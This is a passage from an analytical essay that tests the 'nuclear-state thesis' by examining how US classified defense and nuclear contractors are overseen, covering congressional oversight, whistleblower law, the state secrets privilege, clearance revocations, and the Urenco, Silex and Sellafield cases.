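DCSA's inspectors check whether a contractor protects its secrets, not whether the secret work is lawful, safe or worth the money. Unless someone else checks those things, a company could cheat the Navy or poison its own workers and leave the evidence in a classified file. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But outsiders cannot read a classified document to find out why an official classified it, so enforcing the ban depends on people who have access and are free to object.

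### Congress and the auditors

The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees of Congress oversee most secret contracts. They have cleared staff, hold closed hearings and can refuse to fund a program. The Pentagon must send the defense committees a yearly report on its special access programs and notify them before it starts a new one. But for the most sensitive programs, the Secretary of Defense can leave details out of the report and give them only to the chair and senior minority-party member of each committee. These members may have no one to ask for technical advice.

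The committees also depend on what officials know and choose to tell them. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth attack aircraft, the A-12, under special access rules. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress in April 1990 that the program was on course. Within weeks the companies told the Navy that they were badly behind schedule and could not absorb the extra costs. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. The special access rules had limited how many people could question the companies' figures.

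Auditors examine spending more closely. GAO, which works for Congress, has staff with security clearances. The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines contractors' bills and has a separate branch for classified contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general investigates fraud and can subpoena a company's records. The Secretary of Defense can stop one of the inspector general's inquiries to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons.

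In 1986 a contractor in Virginia told the Navy that a consultant had offered to sell him confidential information about a competitor's bid. The inquiry that followed, Operation Ill Wind, led to the conviction of dozens of consultants, executives and officials, including a former assistant secretary of the Navy. But the inquiry began with a tip, and bribery leaves a trail of payments. A dangerous or unlawful program may leave no such trail, because its accounts may be accurate.

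### The Information Security Oversight Office

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small office in the National Archives, monitors classification across the government and the policies of the contractor program. Its director can order an agency to declassify information classified in violation of the rules, although the agency can appeal to the President. Anyone with authorized access to a secret, including a contractor's employee, can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel.

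ISOO's director chairs the program's advisory committee, NISPPAC, where officials and contractors meet in public. The minutes of its March 2026 meeting show industry members criticizing the government quite freely. They complained that two policies, on sharing information about insider threats and on clearing key managers, had been stuck for more than three years. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that both were almost ready for signature. Industry members also complained that since January 2025 they had received no formal guidance on presidential orders that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

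The committee is a better check on delay than on misconduct. Its members come from government agencies and cleared companies, which both have reasons to keep a scandal quiet. Most of the agenda for its March meeting concerned processing times, software and the cost of compliance. The committee had not met for almost ten months before then, and the members for the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not attend the March meeting.

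### Whistleblowers on a contractor's payroll

Someone inside the company is often the only person who can report misconduct on a secret contract. Suppose an engineer at the drone-boat sensor start-up discovers that her managers falsified test results on the Secret project. She could go to prison for giving the classified results to a newspaper. But a federal statute on defense contractors protects her if she reports the fraud to certain people, including the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO, a member of Congress, the officials who manage the contract, and a manager at the company whose job is to investigate misconduct. Even then, she may give classified details only to someone with the clearance and authority to receive them.

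If the company fires her for the report, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the Pentagon refuses, or if 210 days pass without a decision, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot make her sign these rights away when it hires her.

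This protection is weakest in intelligence work, where secrecy is greatest. The statute does not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or about anything an employee discovered while working for such an agency under contract. In 2018 Congress prohibited reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff who report to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but it left enforcement to the President and gave the staff no right to sue. Edward Snowden has said he went to journalists partly because contractors lacked whistleblower protection. As an NSA contractor he would still fall outside the stronger statute, though neither law protects anyone who gives secrets to the press.

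The engineer could also lose her clearance. Her managers cannot revoke it, but they can report her to DCSA as a security concern, and she may be unable to work while officials investigate. The law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected report. But complaints about such retaliation stay inside the executive branch, and courts are reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, as *Egan* showed.

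She could also sue the start-up under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, brought such a case against her former employer TRW in 1996, alleging that it had exaggerated how well a missile-defense sensor could distinguish warheads from decoys. The government later told the court that the case would expose military secrets, and the judge dismissed it. GAO was still able to examine the disputed test and published a report on it in 2002.

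### The state secrets privilege

The government ended Schwartz's case by invoking the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets it withhold military secrets from a court. The modern rule comes from a lawsuit over the deaths of three engineers who worked for contractors.

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. The engineers on board worked for RCA and the Franklin Institute, a research organization. Their widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, but offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything unclassified. A trial judge then ordered the Air Force to show him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the Air Force refused again, the judge treated negligence as established and awarded damages. An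 appeals court upheld the award.

The Supreme Court overturned that result in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge should probe harder when a plaintiff badly needs the evidence, but no need is great enough to override a valid claim. The Court also said that a judge who is convinced of the danger should not insist on reading the document, even in private. It warned against leaving control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but accepted the Air Force's claim without seeing the report.

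The widows then settled for $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded, according to a petition described in Inside the Air Force (2003). The government later declassified the report, and a daughter of one of the engineers obtained it in 2000. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the records describe the negligence behind the crash and mention the secret equipment without giving any detail. The families went back to court and lost. An appeals court found no fraud, because the Air Force's claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29 itself.

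According to the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher criticized the Court for not having a judge read the report in private. The outcome supports his criticism, since a judge who read it could at least have asked whether the Air Force could remove the references to the equipment and release the rest.

#### Burning waste at Groom Lake

Walter Kasza and Robert Frost were sheet-metal workers employed by contractors at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. Workers there said that the site burned paints, resins and solvents in open trenches, and that the smoke gave them rashes, breathing problems and cancer. Leiby's Washington Post article *The Secrets At Area 51 Deadly, Real* reports that Frost claimed about $300 in lost wages when he fell ill, and that his employer fought the claim. He died before the hearing in 1990. The claim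 failed after a company superintendent testified that nothing had ever been burned at the site.

The two men's widows and several other workers sued the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the federal hazardous waste law. They wanted to know what the workers had breathed in so that doctors could treat them. They did not ask for money. The workers sued under false names because they could face ten years in prison for talking about their jobs.

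The Air Force refused even to confirm that there was hazardous waste at the site. It argued that a foreign intelligence service could combine harmless-looking facts about chemicals into a picture of secret aircraft. A trial judge accepted the privilege although he found the need for the evidence compelling. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The judges reasoned that courts could not order the government to separate innocent facts from secret ones if the innocent facts were part of such a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

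The lawsuit forced regulators and elected officials to deal with the waste, but the workers still did not learn what had made them ill. A few months after they sued, the EPA inspected the site for the first time and gave its report to Nevada officials with the right clearances. The trial judge also ruled that hazardous-waste law required the EPA to publish the report unless the President exempted the site, so President Clinton had to issue an exemption and renew it every year. President George W. Bush issued another in the White House's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2002).

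#### Flights for the CIA

The privilege can also protect a private company. In 2007 the first of five plaintiffs sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that plans flights, over the CIA's secret detention program. The men alleged that the CIA had abducted them and flown them to places where interrogators tortured them, and that Jeppesen had arranged the flights knowing their purpose. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege before Jeppesen had answered the allegations.

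The men had gathered about 1,800 pages of evidence from public sources. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit dismissed their suit by six votes to five, so Jeppesen never had to answer in court for its part. The majority assumed that the men might be able to make their case with that evidence, but held that any trial would carry an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets. It suggested that the government could pay compensation or that Congress could investigate. Later that year Britain settled with a group of former detainees that included two of the men, both former British residents.

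General Dynamics avoided a trial this way before Jeppesen did. Relatives of sailors who died when Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987 sued the company over the ship's defensive gun, which they thought was faulty. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1992 because the families could not prove how the gun worked without military secrets.

#### The cancelled A-12

The Navy blamed General Dynamics and its partner for delays to the A-12 aircraft and demanded the return of $1.35 billion it had already paid them. The companies sued to keep that money and recover about $1.2 billion more. They argued that their delay was excused because the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The government claimed the state secrets privilege over the evidence they needed to prove this.

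The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that neither side could use the courts to make the other pay. If secrecy prevents a company from presenting a plausible defence, the parties stay where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover their further costs. In 2014 they settled the remaining dispute by giving aircraft and other benefits worth about $400 million to the Navy.

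The Court reasoned that the companies and the Navy both knew about the risk when they signed the contract and could have written terms to deal with it. This is fair to a large arms maker, which can raise its price to cover the risk of an unprovable claim. But the engineers' widows, a sheet-metal worker and a man on a CIA flight were outsiders who never negotiated anything, and the same rule leaves injured people like them to bear the loss.

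### Immunity for the telephone companies

Congress may still help a company that the state secrets privilege does not protect. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants since shortly after the September 2001 attacks. Customers sued AT&T and other companies for helping the NSA. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave evidence about a locked room in San Francisco where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. In 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against AT&T, because the government had already disclosed too much about the program for its existence to be a secret.

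Congress ended most of these cases with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The law required a court to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that one of several conditions applied. One condition was that the company had received a written request saying the President had authorized the surveillance and officials had determined it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but not whether the surveillance was legal. A judge dismissed dozens of suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

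The companies had a reasonable case for protection. They had acted at the government's request soon after a terrorist attack, and secrecy would have made it hard for them to defend themselves. People could still sue the government under the law, but the main case against the NSA failed after the government again argued that the evidence was secret. As a result, neither the companies nor the government had to defend the surveillance at a trial.

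The immunity may do more harm by changing how companies respond to future requests. A company that expects its customers to sue has a reason to ask for a warrant. Congress had created such a reason in 1978, after its investigators revealed that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of private cables for decades. Qwest, another telephone company, reportedly refused the NSA's request for its customers' call records because the agency had no court order. Its former chief executive later claimed, while defending himself against insider-trading charges, that the government had retaliated by withholding contracts. No court confirmed his claim.

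### Losing a clearance for political reasons

A government can punish a company it buys from without accusing the company of a crime. In April 2025 President Trump used security clearances to punish SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company with federal contracts. SentinelOne employed Chris Krebs, who had rejected Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election while he was head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

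The White House published the order as *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. It revoked Krebs's clearance and required agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne". The suspensions were to last until officials had reviewed whether the clearances were consistent with the national interest, and the order set no deadline for the review. It accused Krebs of censorship and misconduct in office but made no accusations against SentinelOne's employees.

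SentinelOne promised to cooperate with the review, according to Help Net Security's *Trump orders revocation of security clearances for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne*. The Record reported that Krebs resigned a week after the order, telling colleagues "this is my fight, not the company's". Fewer than ten other employees had clearances, so the direct damage was probably small. A company that depends on secret work would have been at much greater risk, because suspending its key managers' clearances would endanger its facility clearance too. Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025) describes how other cybersecurity companies, many of which also sell to the government, said very little in SentinelOne's defence.

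#### The orders against law firms

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey did fight back against orders Trump issued in March and April 2025 because of their clients, their cases and the lawyers they had hired. According to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*, the orders suspended the clearances of the firms' employees and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, so a contractor could worry about losing business because of its choice of lawyer.

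All four firms sued and won in the trial courts. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reported that nine others made deals with the White House and promised hundreds of millions of dollars in free legal work. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to abandon its appeals, then changed its mind the next day without explanation.

A federal appeals court in Washington heard the appeals on 14 May 2026. The Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026) quotes the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, who said lawyers cannot represent clients properly "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals". The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, replied that decisions about clearances belong to the President. Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026) reports that the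 government considered such decisions beyond review even if the President based them on a person's race or religion.

Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that courts could not review that either, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation.

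The law firms could win most of the case and still lose on clearances. A lawyer who spoke to reporters after the hearing considered the clearance provisions one of the government's best chances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by mid-November 2026, when Simson (2026) reported Clement's view that a divided decision could send the dispute to the Supreme Court, in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*. That week, a judge in Washington ordered the White House to produce its records on the orders and the firms' deals, according to Knezevich (2026) in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*.

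The same appeals court is considering the government's attempt to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented a whistleblower in the Ukraine affair that led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid won in the trial court. His case also matters to contractors' employees, because someone who wants to report misconduct on a secret contract may need a lawyer cleared to hear the details. If lawyers can lose their clearances for representing whistleblowers, fewer will take such cases.

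### How much a contractor can resist

The strongest evidence here against the nuclear-state thesis is how much of this happened in public. Anyone can read the rules on clearances, classification and whistleblowers. Trump published his orders, the law firms challenged them in open court, and four judges ruled against him within months.

But the law firms were unusually able to resist, because they know how to sue, they have many private clients, and most of their work requires no clearance. Even so, more of them made deals than went to court. Contractors that depend on the Pentagon are in a much weaker position. Even companies with many other customers can face this kind of pressure, as the AI company Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

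Private ownership therefore limits secrecy less than it appears to. When the government and a company both want to hide something, as with the flights or the surveillance, the company has little reason to expose it and the privilege may keep it out of court. When they disagree, the government can threaten the company's clearances.

This pressure falls only on companies and professionals who want government work or access. But it goes beyond bounded secrecy when officials use clearances to punish opinions or choices of client that have no bearing on whether someone can keep a secret. If the appeals court accepts the government's argument, an employee who loses a job this way may have to wait for an election or a new law for a remedy.

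## Private firms in the nuclear industry and the test of the thesis

Most of the secrets that cleared contractors keep have nothing to do with nuclear energy, so their record is only indirect evidence about the fears of Hayes, Ayres and Jungk. Much more direct evidence comes from the few companies that run weapons laboratories, enrich uranium, make fuel from uranium that would work in a bomb, or guard power reactors. Some of them also work under a harsher secrecy law than other contractors do.

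### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act calls nuclear secrets Restricted Data. The term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Unlike ordinary military information, this data is secret until an official releases it. The practice dates from the wartime Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified", according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Officials gave little thought to the principles behind the practice until near the end of the war, when they considered releasing some of the information.

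As the government interprets the rule, if a physicist with no clearance and no public money worked out a new bomb design, the design would be secret and she could not publish it. If she gave it to another country intending to harm the United States, she could go to prison for life. Unlike a contractor, she never agreed to secrecy, so the rule goes beyond bounded secrecy when officials enforce it against outsiders like her.

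Officials have seldom tried to enforce nuclear secrecy against people who worked from unclassified sources, and no court has finally settled whether the Constitution allows it. In March 1979 a federal judge forbade *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine published the article. The six-month ban supports Ayres's forecast that judges would give way when a city could be lost, although the ban was lifted and the author stayed free.

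### Companies enter the nuclear industry

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material and nearly every plant that could produce it. The 1954 act let companies build and own reactors under licence. It also let the Atomic Energy Commission share Restricted Data with companies that needed it for civilian work, once their employees had clearances. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel. Meanwhile the commission declassified most of what an engineer needs to know to design and run a power reactor, so secrecy about reactors shrank while the industry grew. Weapons design and much enrichment technology stayed secret.

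The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing in 1975 and runs its own part of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). A company that needs Restricted Data for a licensed plant gets its facility clearance from the NRC, which first examines the company's plan for storing, copying, moving and destroying classified material. Suppliers may need clearances too. In its *Request for Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence and Facility Security Clearance Determination*, American Centrifuge Operating, which runs an enrichment plant in Ohio, asked the NRC to rule on a supplier, Wasson-ECE Instrumentation. The NRC considers foreign ownership once for the licence and again for access to secrets. In a draft review plan, it treats these as separate decisions and applies the NISP Operating Manual only to the second.

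Two private plants hold material of the kind that worried Ayres. BWX Technologies runs both, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, and makes fuel there for the Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker could use directly. The company guards this uranium with its own armed force under NRC rules. It is a much better example for the contractor objection than a firm that holds a secret radar design.

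An earlier company, NUMEC, had a much worse record. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that NUMEC, which processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 200 pounds of it. Some officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, while others thought it was lost in pipes, floors and waste. Investigators never settled the matter. Ayres, in a passage that Winner quotes, thought that after a theft of plutonium the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. Nothing like that followed the loss at Apollo. But officials were unsure that anyone had stolen the uranium, and those who suspected Israel had no reason to expect a bomb in an American city. The case is therefore better evidence of the weakness of NUMEC's safeguards than of how a government would react to a theft by terrorists.

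### Weapons laboratories under contract

Companies and universities also run the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The University of California ran Los Alamos by itself from 1943 to 2006 and now shares the work with two partners. An AT&T subsidiary managed Sandia for more than forty years, and a Honeywell subsidiary does now. The Energy Department owns the buildings, the secrets and the nuclear material, and sets the security rules, while the contractor supplies most of the staff. The contractors' role is more to employ people than to exercise control, so the laboratories are weaker evidence for the objection than the contractors' names suggest.

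The worst loss of secrets at Los Alamos came in 1945, when security was tightest. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb while the Army was censoring the laboratory's mail and restricting where its scientists could go.

Later failures had more ordinary causes. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two other peace activists cut through the fences of Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, and reached the outer wall of the storage building. A private company supplied the guards. Some cameras were broken, and guards used to false alarms responded slowly. A determined thief would have met the same guards. A jury convicted the three activists of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned those convictions in 2015 and they went free after about two years.

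Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, lost his job and was then jailed. He had copied secret weapons codes onto portable tapes, and in December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 offences. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one. Prosecutors never showed that he had given the tapes to anyone, and the judge apologized to him in open court. Lee had accepted the laboratory's rules, so his case falls within the enclave, but his treatment is the kind of harm Ayres predicted when officials weigh one person's liberty against a nuclear danger.

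### A European owner in New Mexico

The most revealing licensed company is Urenco, a European firm that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These can make reactor fuel or, with longer processing, uranium for bombs. Urenco runs a plant near Eunice, New Mexico, which Power Magazine describes as the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the National Enrichment Facility* (2005) lists the project's owners when it applied for a licence. Urenco held 70.5 percent. British, Dutch and German companies each owned a third of Urenco, and the British and Dutch thirds belonged almost entirely to their governments. Westinghouse, which the British government owned through British Nuclear Fuels, held 19.5 percent, and three American electricity companies shared the remaining 10 percent. Foreign interests therefore held 90 percent of a project that needed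 access to Restricted Data.

A drone-sensor start-up with such owners would need a proxy agreement or something close to it. In March 2005, the Energy Department advised the NRC to waive this requirement for Urenco because additional measures "would provide no additional benefit" to national security. The NRC accepted the advice under an agreement between the two agencies. Its report does not give the department's reasoning, but the department probably saw no use in a board of cleared American directors to keep centrifuge secrets from Urenco, because the main ones had come from Urenco.

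Treaties served much of the purpose of a mitigation agreement. A treaty published by the UK government in 1990 let Urenco transfer the classified information that an American joint venture would need for its licences. The 1992 Washington Agreement then set the conditions for bringing the technology into the country and running the plant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). Congress took the opposite approach with its own enrichment company, USEC, and barred the NRC from certifying it if a foreign owner controlled or dominated it.

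The plant still has to follow the contractor rules. In its *Approval of URENCO USA Compliance Plan* (2023), the NRC accepted the company's plan for meeting the operating manual's current requirements. Urenco USA reported an executive's departure from his post to the commission in its *Changes to the Owners, Officers, Directors, and Executive Personnel Form* (2025). Outsiders could also contest the project. According to their *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2005), the Nuclear Information and Resource Service and Public Citizen argued against the licence at a four-day hearing in February 2005. They did not stop the plant, but they presented their evidence to a licensing board whose members had not designed the project.

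One of the plant's known security failures involved a component classified as Confidential-Restricted Data. According to NRC's *2019 Fuel Cycle Facilities*, a contractor's employee took it from storage and put it in a colleague's lunchbox without telling him. The colleague carried it home and found it the next morning. The NRC cited the company for violating several requirements. The component's removal apparently caused no harm, but a spy could have taken it out the same way.

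In the 1970s and 1980s, agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole centrifuge technology from Urenco in Europe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The best-known thief, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. The Netherlands thus upheld his rights as a defendant even though it had failed to protect the technology.

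This loss weakens the contractor objection more than all of DCSA's 815 open violations in 2025. An authoritarian government might not have kept the centrifuge technology safe either, since Khan's network sold the same technology out of Pakistan, which generals ruled for much of that time. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that the three European governments later tightened their protection of Urenco's secrets, and they remained democracies.

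The uranium at Eunice is much less useful to a thief than the machines. The NRC's 2005 review limited the plant to uranium with 5 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The commission raised the limit to 10 percent in October 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC authorizes Urenco USA to produce LEU-plus fuel* (2025). A bomb needs a far higher percentage, so a thief who stole a cylinder would also need an enrichment plant.

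### A laser process from Australia

The second case is an enrichment method that a private company invented outside the United States. Silex Systems, an Australian firm, began work in 1992 on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, and USEC bought the right to develop the process in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy (2001) announced that it had classified certain elements of the process as Restricted Data, calling them "privately generated information".

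Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the government had not used this power for more than twenty years, and that critics considered it an unconstitutional restriction of speech. The newsletter later called the decision unique, but corrected itself after the Energy Department's classification director recalled at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers. Two or so uses in several decades suggest restraint, but the public can't easily check this because an inventor who obeys such an order has good reason to keep quiet about it.

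Unlike the physicist at her kitchen table, Silex wanted American partners and customers, and could expect to need government approval to get them. The order may have limited its freedom to publish, but secrecy also protected its commercial lead.

The process now belongs to Global Laser Enrichment, which is 51 percent Australian and 49 percent Canadian, according to the NRC. On 30 November 2026, two months early, the commission licensed the company to build a $1.76 billion plant in Paducah, Kentucky (WKMS, *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, 2026). The plant will process 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from a government plant, enough for 30 to 40 years of work. The Kentucky Resources Council and several residents had sued to halt the licensing over its environmental review, but a court dismissed the case.

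Outside review was weaker on weapons proliferation, the danger that makes the process secret. Physicists worry that a laser enrichment plant could be small enough for a country to hide. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to require applicants for enrichment licences to assess proliferation risk, and three years later the commission refused. Residents of Paducah could challenge the plant's local effects, but the licensing process gave them little chance to argue that the technology should not exist.

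### Guards, background checks and drug tests

Hardly anything at a commercial reactor is Restricted Data, so most workers there need no clearance. Security is still much heavier than at an ordinary defense contractor, because saboteurs could release radiation. NRC rules require the owner to be able to repel several well-armed attackers who may have help from an employee. The guards work for the electricity company or a private security firm, and the NRC tests them with a mock attack at each site about every three years. In 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to authorize guards to use weapons, including machine guns, that state law would otherwise forbid.

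Anyone entering the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort must first pass a psychological assessment and a check of identity, employment, credit and criminal record. Supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. Each year, the plant carries out random drug and alcohol tests equal in number to at least half the workforce. NRC rules also limit the working hours of people in important jobs.

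Jungk predicted that the nuclear industry would look for signs of instability in its workers' private lives, and to a considerable extent it does. But airline pilots and truck drivers also face random drug tests, so some of this scrutiny comes with any job in which one person's mistake can kill many others. A worker who loses access can ask for a review, but the company's own management normally conducts it. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that a union could take such decisions to an outside arbitrator, which is a useful limit on management but doesn't help workers without a union.

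Private guards can also perform poorly. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed his colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to wait for an emergency. The NRC had received a warning months earlier but had not confirmed it. After a television station aired the video, the plant's owner replaced the security firm. In this case a free press improved security, whereas under the thesis, more security should mean less liberty.

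### The plutonium trade that America gave up

Ayres was writing about a future in which companies would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing) and ship it around the country as new fuel. The United States came close to that future. Nuclear Fuel Services ran a commercial reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972, and a second company had nearly finished a much larger one in South Carolina when President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in April 1977. Later that year the NRC ended its inquiry into whether to license plutonium fuel. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but companies showed little interest. A 2022 Reuters report on WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* page cites cost and the spread of weapons as the reasons Americans had not reprocessed commercially for decades.

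A later plan would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel at the government's Savannah River site. Power Magazine's *NRC Publishes Savannah River MOX Facility Safety Evaluation Report* describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's favourable review of the plant, which a private contractor was to run. The Energy Department cancelled the half-built plant in 2018 after its costs had grown enormously.

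The United States therefore never developed the large-scale commerce in plutonium that Ayres feared, so continued American liberty since 1975 cannot refute his forecast of its effects. A defender of the thesis could add that the country stayed free partly because it rejected plutonium fuel, though officials did so for reasons other than civil liberties.

The question may return. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan for recycling used fuel and to offer surplus plutonium to industry.

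### What happened in Britain and France

Britain did reprocess on a large scale, at the Sellafield site in northwest England, until 2022. Its civil stock of separated plutonium reached about 140 tonnes, the largest in the world. According to Winner, Ayres expected the pressure on courts and legislatures to rise with "the increase in the quantity of plutonium in existence". Britain is therefore a good place to look for that pressure.

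The Atomic Energy Authority (Special Constables) Act 1976 let the authority's own police carry firearms without the certificate that a civilian needs, guard the sites of other designated nuclear companies, escort nuclear material in transit, and pursue anyone they suspected of stealing it. Most ordinary British police were unarmed, and still are. The authority's constables also answered to it rather than to a local body with elected members. In the same year, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution warned that an economy based on plutonium might lead to secret surveillance of employees and the public.

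Some later laws applied beyond the plants. Since 2001, anyone in Britain who recklessly discloses information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site can face up to seven years in prison, even if they never had access to secrets. A 2006 act made trespassing on such sites a specific crime. The nuclear police became a separate force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, in 2005, with a police authority to oversee it. In 2023 Parliament allowed this armed force, created to protect plutonium, to offer its services away from nuclear sites, which is a small but literal example of the spillover Winner described.

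British authorities also carried out surveillance, but its connection with plutonium is doubtful. In 1985 a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, revealed that MI5 had tapped the telephones of people in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The campaign opposed weapons, and MI5's stated concern was communist influence. Undercover police had been infiltrating British protest groups since 1968, including many with no interest in nuclear power. In the 2000s they infiltrated activists who planned to occupy a coal-fired power station, and the risk of plutonium theft cannot explain that operation.

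Ayres was right that plutonium is hard to count. In 2005, workers at Sellafield found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for about eight months without the operator noticing. The fuel contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium, enough for some twenty bombs, though it had stayed inside a sealed concrete cell where no thief could have reached it.

Britain is an imperfect test because it separated plutonium but hardly used it. Most of the stock stayed in guarded storage, and no British power station ran commercially on mixed uranium-plutonium fuel. Winner observed that a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker, and much the same is true of stored plutonium.

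France is closer to the future Ayres described. The state-controlled company Orano separates plutonium at La Hague in Normandy and sends it by road to a fuel factory in the south, about 1,000 kilometres away. Around twenty French reactors have used the resulting fuel. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of the trucks in Chalon-sur-Saône to show how easy it was to find. That summer the government made information about nuclear transport a defence secret, then narrowed the rule after criticism. In 2011 a court convicted the state-controlled electricity company EDF over the hacking of a Greenpeace campaigner's computer, but an appeals court cleared the company two years later.

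These are real pressures on dissent, and Jungk would have recognized them. Yet France has moved tonnes of plutonium along public roads for decades while holding free elections, and its campaigners can take the nuclear industry to court. France is a stronger counterexample to Hayes than the whole American contractor program because it involves plutonium, the material he feared.

### The contractor objection, claim by claim

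The contractor objection rests on the program's record rather than on any particular author's text. It starts from the claim that losing the secrets of some technologies could gravely harm a whole country. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs supports this claim. But the stolen designs helped Pakistan because it was a state that could spend years building factories. Evidence about protecting secrets is therefore of little use for understanding plutonium theft by a small group, except at the few companies that also hold bomb material.

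The next part of the objection is that private firms in the United States guard secrets of this kind. They do, but usually with close government involvement. The Energy Department owns the weapons laboratories, and European governments own much of Urenco. BWX Technologies is the best example of a private company with both the secrets and the material, and its customer is the Navy. The evidence supports a modest claim that companies can do dangerous work under close state supervision, and nobody has tried letting them do it without that supervision.

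The United States has remained a democracy in the meantime, which counts against predictions of a totalitarian state but is compatible with Ayres's forecast of growing pressure. *The Progressive* and Wen Ho Lee both came under that pressure, and both eventually got some relief.

The weakest step is the claim that, if dangerous technology required authoritarian control, private firms in a democracy could not guard it. This follows only if the control has to extend to the whole country. A company can be quite authoritarian on its own premises. It can search its employees, test their urine, forbid them to talk about their work and post guards with machine guns at the gate, while its workers can still vote in elections. Winner expected this kind of enclave around the bomb, so the existence of such companies confirms his view as much as it contradicts Hayes's.

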